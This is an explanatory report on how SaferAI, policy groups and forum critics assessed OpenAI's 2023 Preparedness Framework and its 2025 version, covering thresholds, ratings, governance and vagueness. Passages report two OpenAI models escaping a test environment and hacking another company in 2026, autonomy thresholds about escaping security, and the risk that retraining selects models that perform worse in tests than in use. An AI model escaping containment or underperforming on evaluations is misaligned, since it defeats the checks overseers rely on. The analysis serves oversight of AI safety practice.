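# How outside graders and critics judged OpenAI's 2023 Preparedness Framework

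## What did OpenAI's 2023 framework promise, and what could outsiders grade?

The Preparedness Framework is a voluntary policy that sets out how OpenAI measures catastrophic risks from its AI models and when it will hold a model back. OpenAI published a beta version on 18 December 2023 and replaced it with version 2 in April 2025. Between those dates SaferAI, a non-profit that rates how AI companies manage risk, sent OpenAI comments on the beta and published a rating of the company. Policy researchers and writers on AI safety forums also criticised the text, mainly for its vague wording and for how much it left to OpenAI's judgement.

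Researchers use the term "safety framework" for a policy in which a company names dangerous things its models might become able to do, and commits in advance to safeguards it will have in place by the time they can. Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, counted only four published examples by September 2024. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and OpenAI followed in December.

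### What OpenAI tracked

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) defines a catastrophic risk as one that could cause "hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage" or the severe harm or death of many people. This definition includes human extinction but also much smaller disasters.

OpenAI's framework tracked four categories of risk: cybersecurity, CBRN threats (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear), persuasion, and model autonomy, which covers a model's ability to copy itself, gather resources or do AI research without people. OpenAI promised to rate each one low, medium, high or critical, and to keep searching for "unknown unknowns", dangers that fit none of the four.

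A capability threshold, a description of what a model can do, marks the start of each level. The upper two levels matter most, because OpenAI's promises depend on them:

| Category | High | Critical |
|---|---|---|
| Cybersecurity | Without human help, the model develops valuable attacks on well-defended targets, or carries out a whole operation from a detailed plan | The model does this for software of every kind, or invents and runs a new attack strategy from a bare goal |
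| CBRN | An expert can develop a new kind of threat with the model's help, or someone with basic training can make a CBRN threat | An expert can develop a highly dangerous new threat, anyone at all can make a known one, or the model completes the whole production cycle itself |
| Persuasion | The model's content persuades as well as a "country-wide change agent" | The content can convince almost anyone to act against their natural interest |
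| Model autonomy | The model does open-ended machine-learning work that is a significant step towards self-improvement | The model survives and replicates in the wild, escapes OpenAI's current security, or does AI research fully on its own |

The original wording is sometimes quite technical. At the critical level in cybersecurity, for instance, a model can develop "functional zero-day exploits of all severity levels". A zero-day exploit is an attack through a flaw that the software's makers do not yet know about. Other thresholds are looser, and OpenAI called its estimates of the levels "speculative".

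OpenAI was to give each model two ratings in each risk category. For pre-mitigation risk, it would test the most dangerous version it knew how to make, including versions trained for a particular misuse and left without safeguards. For post-mitigation risk, it would run the same tests on the model with its safeguards in place, such as training to refuse harmful requests. Both ratings would go into a table called the Scorecard. A model's overall rating was its highest category rating, so a model rated low in three categories and medium in one counted as medium.

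### The three safety baselines

OpenAI tied these ratings to three rules, its safety baselines:

- Security: if a model reaches at least "high" pre-mitigation risk in any category, or OpenAI forecasts that it will, OpenAI hardens its security against theft of the model. The hardening must be in place by the time the model reaches "high".
- Deployment: OpenAI deploys only models with a post-mitigation score of "medium" or below.
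- Further development: OpenAI develops further only models with a post-mitigation score of "high" or below.

The security rule was based on pre-mitigation risk, meaning how dangerous a model is without its safeguards, because a thief who copies a model can strip them out. The other two rules were based on the risk that remains after safeguards, so OpenAI could release a model with high or even critical underlying capabilities if it judged that the safeguards brought the risk down to medium. It noted that restricting a model to trusted users might be enough. The development rule also had an exception for work that makes a model safer, and for critical pre-mitigation risk OpenAI also required dependable evidence that the model would not start critical-level tasks unless explicitly told to.

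None of the three rules applies to a model that OpenAI rates medium before mitigation. Whether the rules apply therefore depends almost entirely on where the line between medium and high falls and who decides a model's rating.

### Who decided

The work started with the Preparedness team, which ran the tests, kept the Scorecard and wrote a monthly report. On launch day, Axios' *OpenAI touts 'scientific approach' to measure catastrophic risk* reported that the team had four people, with plans for 15 to 20.

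Suppose the Preparedness team found that a newly trained model had reached high risk in persuasion, which is one of OpenAI's own worked examples. The report would go to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), an internal group with members from across the company, and to OpenAI's board and leadership (the CEO or someone the CEO had named). The SAG would weigh the evidence and agree on safeguards with the Preparedness team. Its chair would then send the case and a draft of the next steps to the leadership. The CEO would make the decision. The board would automatically receive the paperwork and could reverse the decision or order a different course.

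The SAG's role in this was advisory. OpenAI's leadership appointed its members and chair in consultation with the board, and could make decisions without the SAG. OpenAI wrote "for the avoidance of doubt" that the SAG had no power to "filibuster".

That left the board as the only body that could stop the CEO. On paper, the board could step in, but a launch did not have to wait for its approval. OpenAI published the beta framework a month after the board had fired the CEO, Sam Altman, and he had returned.

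OpenAI later strengthened the board's oversight without rewriting the beta framework. On 16 September 2024, the company announced in *An update on our safety & security practices* that the board's Safety and Security Committee would become an independent oversight committee led by Zico Kolter, a computer scientist at Carnegie Mellon University. Together with the full board, the committee could delay a release until OpenAI had dealt with safety concerns. Anyone who graded OpenAI that autumn from the December 2023 text alone would have missed this change.

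### The promised checks

OpenAI promised to run its evaluations often enough to catch any non-trivial change in a model's capabilities before, during and after training. It would run them after any major algorithmic breakthrough and each time "effective compute" more than doubled. Effective compute is roughly the computing power used to train a model, adjusted for better algorithms.

Independent third parties would audit the evaluations and the safeguards, either by reproducing the results or by reviewing the methods. The Safety Advisory Group (SAG) would decide how often to hold audits, and the leadership or the board could ask for one at any time. OpenAI hedged this promise in its worked examples, where audits would take place "assuming qualified and effective auditors can be found". The SAG would also call for safety drills to rehearse for a fast-moving emergency, recommended at least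 once a year.

These checks did not all bind OpenAI equally. The compute rule had a numerical trigger. Decisions about audits, drills and changes to the framework itself went through the same chain as everything else, from the SAG's chair to the CEO, and the board could overrule them.

### Design, implementation and compliance

Outsiders can judge the framework's design mostly from its published text, by asking whether the policy would keep risk acceptably low if OpenAI followed it exactly. Implementation is how well OpenAI puts the text into practice, including whether its tests can detect a dangerous capability and whether its safeguards work. Compliance is the narrower question of whether OpenAI did what it said it would do.

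A company can comply perfectly with a weak policy, or run excellent tests but skip an audit it promised. Alaga and colleagues' rubric similarly gives separate grades for a framework's effectiveness, the company's likely adherence to it, and whether third parties can vouch for either. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (Homewood, Williams and colleagues, 2025) uses a slightly different division, with an "adequacy review" that covers design and implementation together and a "compliance review" that covers adherence alone. It also explains that outsiders often can't tell whether a company complies because the people who carry out a framework know more about it than almost anyone else, including the company's board and any staff who see little of the work.

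### What was public in late 2024

The beta document had a section for the Scorecard, but OpenAI filled it with an invented example. Real ratings appeared eight months later, on 8 August 2024, in OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (a system card is a company's safety report on a model). GPT-4o had launched about three months earlier, in May. On the SAG's recommendation, OpenAI rated the model borderline medium for persuasion and low for everything else, so medium overall.

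The evidence behind those ratings was fairly detailed. Overall, GPT-4o's articles and chatbots were no more persuasive than professional human writing, though they were more persuasive in three of twelve cases. In hacking competitions, the model solved 19% of the high-school problems, none of the college-level ones and 1% of the professional ones. It failed all 100 trials of tasks that involved replicating itself or acquiring resources.

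The *OpenAI o1 System Card* (OpenAI, 12 September 2024) rated the company's next major model, o1-preview, medium risk for persuasion and for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) threats, and low risk for cybersecurity and autonomy. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group (SAG) gave the same ratings after mitigation as before, "to err on the side of caution".

These cards let outsiders start judging how OpenAI implemented the framework. Zach Stein-Perlman, who ran AI Lab Watch, another project that graded AI companies on safety, wrote in a forum post, *GPT-4o system card*, that he had seen no mention of fine-tuning (extra training) in the tests. OpenAI had promised to test versions trained for misuse. His complaint was too sweeping, because the card mentions "custom training where relevant" and describes a special GPT-4o that answered dangerous biology questions without refusing. But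 for the hacking tests, OpenAI described only software tools and repeated attempts.

A second post, *OpenAI's CBRN tests seem unclear*, examined the medium rating for o1-preview. OpenAI argued for medium rather than high because novices would still lack laboratory skills that the model could not replace. It was developing a hands-on laboratory test of this claim but had not finished it when it released the model. Under the deployment rule, a high rating would have delayed the release until safeguards lowered the risk. The objection shows that a decisive judgement rested on indirect evidence, though it does not prove that the rating was wrong.

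Outside testers had a limited role. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous capabilities, and Apollo Research, which tests them for scheming against their overseers, assessed GPT-4o only after OpenAI had launched its text version. METR received o1-preview on 3 September and stopped testing on 9 September. OpenAI reported that METR could not confidently put an upper limit on the model's capabilities in that time. Both groups ran their own tests, which were useful but were not the promised audit, in which a third party would check OpenAI's evaluations.

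The best public evidence on whether OpenAI followed the framework came from a leak. In July 2024 the Sun Journal carried a Washington Post report, based on three anonymous sources, that testers had squeezed the GPT-4o evaluations into one week to meet a launch date set by OpenAI's leaders. OpenAI had invited staff to a launch party before the testing began. "We basically failed at the process," one of the sources said. A member of the Preparedness team replied that a week had been enough but conceded that this was "not the best way to do it". An OpenAI spokesperson denied that the company had cut corners.

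OpenAI probably didn't break its own policy on this point, since the beta text sets no minimum time for testing or for the SAG's review. The episode reflects badly on how OpenAI implemented the policy, and arguably on a design that allowed it. The documents that would settle more of this question, such as the monthly reports and the SAG's advice, were internal.

Publishing ratings has not made compliance easy to judge either. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked another AI company, Hugging Face. Nolan (2026) reported in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has…* that several experts thought the models had crossed the critical threshold for cybersecurity, at which OpenAI had promised to halt development. One of them, Tyler Johnson of the watchdog group the Midas Project, acknowledged that the phrase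 "of all severity levels", which Version 2 kept from the beta framework, left room for dispute. OpenAI did not say whether its models had met the threshold.

The main dates are these:

- 18 December 2023: OpenAI publishes the beta framework.
- 2 October 2024: SaferAI's first ratings of AI companies appear, as Chow (2024), in *Top AI Labs Have 'Very Weak' Risk Management, Study Says*, reported that day.
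- 11 December 2024: The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, publishes its first index of AI companies, *AI Safety Index 2024*, with a D+ for OpenAI.
- 15 April 2025: OpenAI replaces the beta framework with version 2, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025).

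## How did SaferAI rate OpenAI's risk management?

SaferAI, which is based in France, judged OpenAI several times in 2024 and 2025. It began with written comments on the beta framework and later published scores that compared OpenAI with its rivals. The comments are more informative about the beta framework, because none of the scores covered that document alone.

### Feedback on the beta framework

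SaferAI submitted *A Brief Assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework & Some Suggestions for Improvement* to OpenAI as feedback. The document is undated but probably comes from early 2024. It cites research from that year, and *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) lists a related SaferAI comparison dated 19 January 2024.

SaferAI compared the beta framework with Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and preferred OpenAI's text on several points. OpenAI promised to test its models at every doubling of effective compute, while Anthropic promised to test at every fourfold increase. SaferAI called OpenAI's plan the wiser one "if they're able to stick to it". It noted that in-context learning, a model's ability to pick up a task from examples in its prompt, had emerged fully over a fivefold increase in compute, and argued that another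 important ability might emerge over a threefold increase, between two of Anthropic's tests.

SaferAI also liked the safety drills, the dedicated Preparedness team and the board's power to reverse the CEO's decisions. It welcomed the search for unknown risks, since tests for known dangers usually miss them. It praised OpenAI's plan to forecast risks, because a company that can predict a dangerous capability doesn't have to train the model to discover it.

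SaferAI made ten recommendations. Some were simple: appoint outsiders to the Safety Advisory Group (SAG), publish evaluation results where possible, share incident reports with other labs, and measure safety culture with methods from nuclear safety. It also wanted OpenAI to explain how it would handle better prompting, fine-tuning and software tools, which can make a model more dangerous long after its release.

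SaferAI argued that the thresholds for "high" and "critical" risk were often set far too high. It considered it unacceptable that OpenAI could, under its current security, train a model capable of helping an undergraduate make a bioweapon. This is slightly unfair, because such a model would count as high risk, and OpenAI had promised to strengthen its security by then. But SaferAI had good reason to ask how much stronger that security would be. It proposed that only a state should be able to steal a model rated medium, and that nobody, even a state spending billions, should be able to steal one rated high.

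SaferAI's most technical recommendation concerned what OpenAI would do when a model crossed a threshold during training. The naive method is to go back to the last saved copy, change something such as the mix of training data, and train again until the model passes. SaferAI argued that changes late in training tend to be shallow, so the dangerous ability may survive. It also argued that repeated attempts favour models that are good at passing the tests, including models that perform worse in tests than in real use.

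A model could also end up just below the threshold in every category. SaferAI thought such a model might be more dangerous than one just above a single threshold, but OpenAI's rule set the overall rating at the highest category rating. SaferAI preferred removing the dangerous knowledge itself or predicting the problem before the final training run, though it admitted that both methods still needed research.

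### Capability thresholds are not risk levels

SaferAI's first recommendation was its most important, partly because it offered a way to settle the argument over where to set thresholds. Many other industries define risk as a combination of how likely a harm is and how severe it would be. OpenAI called its four levels "risk" levels but defined them by what a model can do.

SaferAI showed how to get from one to the other with the "high" threshold for CBRN threats:

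1. Start with the capability. The model helps an expert develop a new kind of threat, or helps someone with basic training make a CBRN threat.
2. Describe a way this could cause harm. In SaferAI's example, an employee leaks the trained model, and a bioterrorist uses it to create a new threat that kills 1% of the population.
3. Estimate the likelihood and the damage. For leaks, OpenAI could look at the record of software companies of similar value. For other steps it could ask experts, perhaps with the Delphi method, in which experts give separate estimates, see how the group answered and then revise.
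4. Do the same for other scenarios and use the results to judge the total risk.

SaferAI was willing to accept very rough estimates, such as a range from 0.1% to 1%. It didn't multiply its figures, but as an illustration, assume this range is the chance that the leak scenario happens at some point in the model's lifetime. If the scenario killed 1% of the world's population of about 8 billion, or 80 million people, the expected number of deaths would be 80,000 to 800,000.

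Even an estimate with a tenfold range can be enough to make a decision. If a company had said it would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, the model would fail at both ends of the range. If the limit were 200,000, the estimate wouldn't settle whether the model passed, but everyone could see what the disagreement was about.

The example also shows that a capability rating leaves out how likely a scenario is. Better protection against leaks might make the scenario ten times less likely without changing the model's abilities. OpenAI's post-mitigation ratings would not capture this because they came from the same tests of the model, and testing whether a model refuses to help a bioterrorist doesn't measure how likely an employee is to leak the model.

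SaferAI accepted that a first attempt at estimating these risks might feel "very noisy" but expected the estimates to improve with each round, as they had in the nuclear industry. This is more convincing for leaks than for bioterrorism. Companies can learn from past leaks, but there is no comparable record of terrorists using AI to build new weapons, and practice may not do much to improve estimates of something that has never happened. Publishing a rough estimate would still let outsiders dispute it.

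SaferAI acknowledged that OpenAI might already have done such exercises privately and, if so, wanted it to publish the numbers. OpenAI's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0*, submitted under a G7 reporting scheme, describes risk modelling by the company's safety teams and a company-wide risk framework based partly on general risk-management principles. So OpenAI does seem to do some of this work internally.

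### The October 2024 ratings

SaferAI's first ratings scored six companies from 0 to 5. Anthropic came first with 2.2, labelled "moderate". SaferAI rated OpenAI and Google DeepMind "weak" and Meta and Mistral AI "very weak", while xAI came last with 0. Chow reported OpenAI's label but not its score, which must have been below 2.2.

The researchers looked at how each company modelled threats, reduced risks and carried out red teaming (attacking a model to find its flaws), but did no red teaming themselves. Stelling and colleagues later explained that this first round drew on all of a company's public documents, including system cards and research papers. OpenAI's "weak" rating therefore applied to its whole public record of risk management, and quoting it as a grade for the beta framework is a mistake.

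SaferAI's reliance on public documents also explains xAI's zero. Siméon Campos, SaferAI's founder, told Chow that xAI had published almost nothing about risk management. A company that managed risk well but published nothing about it would have scored just as badly.

Campos presented the ratings as a stopgap until governments did their own assessments. California's governor had just vetoed a bill to regulate AI. SaferAI's main funders were Founders Pledge, a non-profit, and the investor Jaan Tallinn. Yoshua Bengio, one of the best-known AI researchers, endorsed the ratings, saying "We can't let them grade their own homework." That is a good reason to have outside graders, but it isn't evidence that any particular grade is right.

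SaferAI took its standards largely from industries such as nuclear power and aviation. One might object that these industries have had decades to develop their methods, often by learning from accidents, and that a reactor is much better understood than a large AI model. Campos replied to Chow that high-risk industries already deal with very different objects and still share similar principles. That seems right for matters like audits and clear responsibility for decisions, but it is less clear for probability estimates, which need data.

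Other critics' arguments imply the opposite, that the nuclear standard is too lenient for AI. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit concerned with extinction risk from AI, examined five safety frameworks, including OpenAI's beta text. Its paper *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* (2025) describes them as falling below the basic standards of mature fields, even though those fields face much smaller catastrophes and assess systems that cannot sabotage the assessment. Stelling and colleagues similarly argue that AI companies can't rely on learning from accidents, because some possible harms are irreversible.

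### The 2025 scores

SaferAI published new ratings in July 2025, after version 2 had replaced the beta framework, and gave OpenAI 33%. It now used 65 criteria, each scored from 0% for something a company doesn't mention to 100% for an exemplary commitment. A framework gets 25% if it partly addresses a criterion and 50% if it addresses it moderately well but with important gaps. Firm promises score higher than phrases like "we may consider".

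The paper by Stelling and colleagues, which first appeared in December 2025, sets out this method in full for 12 companies. OpenAI again scored 33%, just behind Anthropic, and the median was 18%. The four areas count equally:

| Area | OpenAI | Anthropic | Median of 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk identification | 32% | 26% | 16% |
| Risk analysis and evaluation | 28% | 21% | 17% |
| Risk treatment (safeguards and monitoring) | 38% | 41% | 21% |
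| Risk governance | 35% | 49% | 20% |
| Overall | 33% | 34% | 18% |

The one-point gap between the two leaders means very little, because OpenAI's governance score appears elsewhere in the paper as 39%, which would tie them.

OpenAI did well on some points that SaferAI had raised in its early feedback. It scored 90% for both board oversight and having an advisory committee, the SAG. But it scored only 50% for the SAG's power to challenge management, because OpenAI's leaders can decide without the SAG, and it scored 0% for internal audit. SaferAI had also asked OpenAI to state how secure its models must be against theft. OpenAI scored 10% on that criterion, the lowest of any company.

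The central objection also still applied. In version 2, OpenAI counted a harm as severe if it killed or gravely injured thousands of people or caused hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage, but it didn't state what probability of such a harm it would accept. Stelling and colleagues give an example of a complete risk tolerance: less than a 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in economic damage. OpenAI scored 10% on this criterion, and no company scored higher.

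Some thresholds in version 2 are more precise. One depends on whether AI lets OpenAI achieve a generation's worth of model improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. This is easier to measure than "a significant step towards self-improvement", but it is still a capability. The Future of Life Institute (2025) found that OpenAI uses threat models, which the SAG reviews and approves, but that version 2 contains no list of risk scenarios and no complete risk models.

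Stelling and colleagues call their criteria an "aspirational benchmark" and accept that low scores may be natural in such a young field. Their best evidence that companies could do better is that a hypothetical company that copied the best existing practice on every criterion would score 51%, the "peer ceiling". For risk analysis and evaluation, the ceiling is only 28%, and they suggest that the necessary methods may not exist yet.

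This last figure looks too low. OpenAI scored 28% in that area, and other companies beat it on individual criteria, so a company that copied the best practice on each criterion should score higher. But no company has shown how to state a risk tolerance with both a probability and a severity, so the objection that SaferAI asks for something untried is partly justified here.

A more serious limit is that the researchers scored whether a commitment exists, not how good it is. A company can earn high marks for defining thresholds even if it sets them too high to catch a dangerous model in time. SaferAI made exactly this complaint about the thresholds in the beta framework, and the 2025 method cannot detect the problem.

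The 2024 rating and the 2025 score can't be compared to see whether OpenAI improved because the 2025 round, unlike the 2024 one, covered only frameworks. Semafor's *AI risk management practices are severely lacking* (2025) described the October 2024 round as "the same analysis" applied to earlier frameworks, but Stelling and colleagues contradict this. Google DeepMind complained that the newer ratings ignored some of its safety work. The researchers did this deliberately because they wanted to grade standing commitments and avoid favouring companies that publish more.

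The scale changed too. Anthropic's earlier 2.2 out of 5 (44%) and its 34% in the later paper measure different things, so the ten-point difference doesn't show a decline. OpenAI's framework had also changed. A fair comparison would require scoring the beta framework on the same 65 criteria, but the 2025 scores cover only version 2.

Stelling and colleagues compare the two texts directly on one criterion, having a process to identify unknown risks, and the older text does better. The beta framework included a dedicated workstream for finding new categories of risk, one of the features SaferAI had praised. In the 2025 assessment, no company, including OpenAI, scored above 10% on this criterion.

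## Was the framework too vague, and did it leave too much to OpenAI's discretion?

Most critics of the beta framework's wording also liked the framework. On the day OpenAI published it, Stein-Perlman (2023) wrote in *OpenAI: Preparedness framework* that it was "a good day for AI safety". A day later he took back most of the praise because he feared that a model could kill everyone without reaching "critical" in any category. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz wrote in *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* that the document had exceeded his expectations but was "very vague".

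Forum user Akash found OpenAI's framework much clearer than Anthropic's policy in *OpenAI's Preparedness Framework: Praise & Recommendations*, and thought there was about an 80% chance that policymakers and other non-experts would agree. The Federation of American Scientists, a US policy group, called both companies' policies "net-positive" but "underspecified" and "insufficiently conservative" in *Scaling AI Safely*, its submission to the federal standards agency NIST.

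Akash and Mowshowitz can both be right. The beta framework's plan is easy to follow. OpenAI tests a model, rates it and holds it back if the rating is too high. It is much harder to tell which test result would earn a "high" rating, or which safeguards would lower that rating.

### Where the wording was loose

OpenAI included several pages of sample tests with placeholder letters for results. In one, biology students try to write instructions for developing a dangerous biological agent, using either a search engine alone or a search engine and GPT, and the result is "X% vs X%". OpenAI clearly labelled these tests as illustrations, and Akash was glad it included them. But OpenAI didn't specify how large a gap between the two groups would move a model from medium to high risk.

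One of the framework's thresholds refers to "meaningfully improved assistance", and the Federation of American Scientists pointed out that reasonable people would disagree about what that looks like. Some thresholds did have numbers, and OpenAI's example of medium risk in cybersecurity was a model that more than halves the time a key task takes. Mowshowitz thought persuasion was the worst example of vagueness and wanted OpenAI to say how many people a model must persuade, of what, and under what conditions.

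OpenAI was also vague about security. Once a model reached "high", stronger protection "might require" measures such as limiting access to a short list of named people. Mowshowitz objected to the word "might" and thought OpenAI should have taken some of these steps years earlier. Akash wanted a standard that specified who should be unable to steal a model: criminals and other non-state groups by the time it reached "high", and states by the time it reached "critical". That the science is young is a poor excuse for the vagueness, since Anthropic had published a commitment of this kind three months earlier.

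The framework was vaguest about what would count as enough mitigation. Akash described two readings consistent with the text. Under the loose reading, OpenAI could fine-tune a dangerous model until PhD students could no longer trick it into producing weapon designs. Under the strict one, OpenAI would stop until it understood much better how its models work. Mowshowitz made a similar point using a scale on which medium is 2 and high is 3. He could accept safeguards that brought a model down to a solid 2.0, but not training against the tests until it scored 2.9.

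Critics also thought OpenAI had set several thresholds too high. Mowshowitz imagined a model that lets many ordinary programmers carry out serious cyberattacks, as long as they keep helping it. OpenAI could have released such a model, because the "high" threshold required a model to work "without human intervention".

His objection to the "critical" level was more basic. OpenAI would stop developing a critical model until safeguards brought the risk back to "high", but by then the model would already exist. The Federation of American Scientists made the same argument with one of OpenAI's own examples, a model that can escape the company's current security and so, by definition, can get around the measures meant to contain it. OpenAI had partly foreseen this and promised to act on forecasts and have safeguards ready in time, but that helps only if the forecasts are good.

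### Following one model through the process

In an invented example, OpenAI tests a new model without safeguards early in 2024. Students who use it write workable instructions 35% of the time, compared with 20% for students who have only a search engine.

1. The Preparedness team has to decide whether a gain of 15 percentage points is "meaningful". It proposes a pre-mitigation rating of high for CBRN threats, and the Safety Advisory Group (SAG) and the CEO agree. To check this, an outsider would need the version without safeguards, which only OpenAI can provide. If the team had wrongly chosen medium, none of the safety baselines would apply, and the public might never hear that the result was close. OpenAI had not promised in the beta framework to publish its Scorecard.
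2. OpenAI's Security team strengthens the protection against theft and also assesses whether it is strong enough. All the evidence is internal. Outsiders would probably learn of a mistake only if someone stole the model and the theft became public.
3. OpenAI trains the model to refuse dangerous requests and repeats the test. Students now do no better than with a search engine, so the Preparedness team proposes a post-mitigation rating of medium and the SAG agrees. Outsiders can check this judgement fairly well by trying to get past the refusals, but only after the release.
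4. Independent auditors could repeat the student test or review its design, and might catch a mistake in either rating. But the SAG decides how often audits happen, subject to the CEO's final say, so there may be none before this launch. OpenAI also made no promise to publish what auditors found.
5. The CEO approves the release on the SAG's advice. The board can reverse the decision. Its outside directors are the nearest thing to an external check at this stage, but they rely mainly on reports that OpenAI's staff wrote.

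OpenAI could also get through the third step by restricting a model to "trusted parties," which it noted could be an effective mitigation. Suppose it gives the model only to 40 biology laboratories. The model is as capable as before, and the risk falls only because fewer people can use it. The medium rating then depends on how well OpenAI vetted the laboratories and how well they guard their access, neither of which the student test measures. Fewer outsiders can test the model, too. Mowshowitz thought this kind of restriction could work for CBRN threats and perhaps cybersecurity. For persuasion and autonomy, he wanted far tighter limits, such as cutting the model off from other computers.

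OpenAI could also change the rules, including the "high" threshold, through the same decision-making process. It did not promise to consult outsiders or give notice.

Mowshowitz proposed giving the Preparedness team, the SAG, the leadership and the board each a veto over risky steps. He compared OpenAI's arrangement to the launch of the space shuttle Challenger, which engineers could advise against but not stop. Akash proposed vetoes for only the SAG's chair and the head of the Preparedness team.

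A reader replied to Akash that a company might appoint someone less cautious or perceptive if the post came with a veto over launches, and that a sharp adviser without a veto may be more useful than a veto-holder who never spots a problem. This is a good objection while the CEO appoints the SAG, but it would be weaker if the board did.

### METR described these policies without grading OpenAI's

METR did much to establish this kind of policy. In September 2023, under its old name ARC Evals, it published a post explaining why companies should have "responsible scaling policies" and what to include in them. It had also helped Anthropic write one. The post came out three months before OpenAI's beta framework, so it contains no assessment of the framework.

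METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists what companies' policies share, including conditions for halting development, methods for bringing out a model's full abilities, and internal and external oversight. It notes that each policy "reflects a distinct approach to AI risk management". It would be wrong to quote this description as approval or criticism of OpenAI.

One of METR's general arguments does apply to the beta framework. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) argues that testing a model just before release does nothing to catch misbehaviour during training or internal use. OpenAI had promised to test during training as well, but it defined "deployment" as release for "external impact", so its deployment rule did not stop staff from using a model rated high. Akash worried about this for autonomy, where "high" meant a model that could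 take a significant step towards improving itself. He thought that if OpenAI used such a model for its own research, there was a substantial chance that progress would run out of control.

### The case for leaving room

OpenAI had reasons to be vague. It called the document a beta, admitted that its thresholds were speculative and invited corrections. Mowshowitz reported that a biologist had dismissed the proposed CBRN tests as nonsense. Mowshowitz thought this was too harsh, because OpenAI hadn't yet meant the tests as instructions anyone could follow.

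Rigid rules can also fail. The Federation of American Scientists, which wanted more numbers, warned that companies might follow checklists that soon became obsolete instead of using their judgement. If OpenAI had set the limit for "high" at a gain of 20 points in the invented example, the model would pass with a gain of 15, even if experts who read the students' instructions found them alarmingly good.

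This is a fair defence of loose thresholds, but it doesn't explain why the CEO should be able to act without the SAG. OpenAI could have given the SAG a veto without any advance in the science of testing.

The better defence of the CEO's power is that the board could overrule him. Mowshowitz welcomed this because it gave the directors an option short of firing the CEO. He noted that, in theory, whoever has the right to overrule a decision is the one making it, but he doubted whether the directors would feel able to use that right in practice.

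OpenAI's September 2024 changes partly answered him. The board's Safety and Security Committee now consisted of Zico Kolter, Adam D'Angelo, Paul Nakasone and Nicole Seligman, so Sam Altman no longer had a seat. OpenAI said that its leaders would brief the committee on the safety evaluations for major releases, and that the committee had already reviewed those for o1. These briefings and the new power to delay a launch gave the directors more power, but the thresholds did not change. OpenAI promised "clearly defined success criteria" for launches in a later framework.

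### What version 2 made clearer

In version 2, OpenAI addressed many of the complaints about vagueness, though seldom completely:

| Complaint about the beta framework | Change in version 2 | What remained open |
|---|---|---|
| Sample tests had no real results or cut-offs | OpenAI sets scores in advance that suggest a model has reached a threshold | The scores are not in the framework, and the final decision rests on "holistic judgment" |
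| Security "might require" certain measures | OpenAI lists required practices for high-capability models, including outside security audits | OpenAI does not say which attackers it must be able to stop |
| Nobody knew which safeguards would be enough | A Safeguards Report matches each route to severe harm with safeguards and evidence that they work | Safeguards must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, with no figure attached |
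| The deployment rule ignored use inside OpenAI | Large-scale internal use of a model rated high for cybersecurity requires safeguards against the model itself | A model rated high for self-improvement requires only security controls |

The last row leaves Akash's main worry about internal use largely unanswered.

The biggest improvement in version 2 was in how OpenAI judges safeguards. OpenAI now called it a "flawed approach" to rerun the capability tests on the safeguarded model, as in step 3 of the example. It would have to consider how well the refusals hold up against expert attackers, how quickly its monitoring catches misuse, or how carefully it checks who gets access. It also promised to publish its reasons for releasing a major model and, for models above the "high" threshold, information about the safeguards. Outsiders could then at least read the argument, with some details removed.

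OpenAI moved some thresholds in the direction its critics wanted. Under the beta framework, a model reached the critical level in cybersecurity only if it could find and exploit flaws in "all software projects". Mowshowitz had suggested "a substantial percentage", and OpenAI changed the wording to "many hardened real-world critical systems". The "high" threshold now covers any model that removes existing bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, which might include the model Mowshowitz imagined.

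In version 2, OpenAI narrowed the "high" risk level for biological and chemical threats. The level used to include a model that helped an expert develop a new but fairly weak threat. Now a new threat counts only if it is "highly dangerous", and it falls under the critical level. Yet OpenAI had argued in the beta framework that weak new threats were an early sign of catastrophic ones.

### What OpenAI dropped, and the clause on competitors

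OpenAI removed persuasion from the tracked categories, saying it didn't fit the new definition of severe harm and that many of its dangers needed society-wide solutions. It moved nuclear and radiological threats, along with a model's ability to survive and replicate on its own, to a list of research topics. It also dropped the rule to test at every doubling of effective compute and "deprioritized" safety drills, which Akash had wanted monthly, in favour of continuous attempts to break its safeguards.

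Other changes gave OpenAI more discretion. In the beta framework, OpenAI had promised that independent third parties would audit its evaluations. In version 2, third parties would evaluate a model if OpenAI thought the release warranted deeper testing, and then only "when available and feasible". OpenAI also no longer promised to consult the board about the SAG's members, and the CEO could still reject the SAG's advice or decide without it.

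A new clause allows OpenAI to relax its safeguards if another company releases a high or critical model without comparable protection. The reasoning is that OpenAI's precautions achieve less if people can get the same dangerous help elsewhere. OpenAI must first confirm "rigorously" that such a release has happened and judge that relaxing its safeguards would not meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must also announce the change, keep its safeguards more protective than the other company's and share information to show that they are.

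These are real limits, and the public announcement would let outsiders challenge the decision. But OpenAI itself judges the effect on overall risk, and a careless competitor can lower the standard OpenAI has to meet. The Federation of American Scientists had said that a narrower clause in Anthropic's 2023 policy, for extreme emergencies, could undermine the credibility of the rest of that policy. The beta framework had no such clause.

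Coggins, Saeri and colleagues (2025) give the harshest analysis of version 2, in *The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation practices*. They classified what the policy says OpenAI's leaders, the SAG and the board's safety committee may or must do, on a scale from "allow" to "demand". They concluded that the policy requests some evaluations but demands none, and allows the CEO to release models against the SAG's advice.

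These critics are right about the CEO's power under the text, but some of their other arguments are weak. They say the framework makes no demands, partly because it is "nothing more than a PDF file", but that objection would apply equally to any written policy. They also fault OpenAI for prioritising only three of 24 categories of AI risk, though the 24 include unfair discrimination and environmental harm, which a policy on catastrophes has little reason to cover. And they state that the CEO co-leads the board's safety committee, citing the announcement of its creation, which OpenAI's September 2024 changes had made out of date a year before they wrote.

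### The 2026 documents

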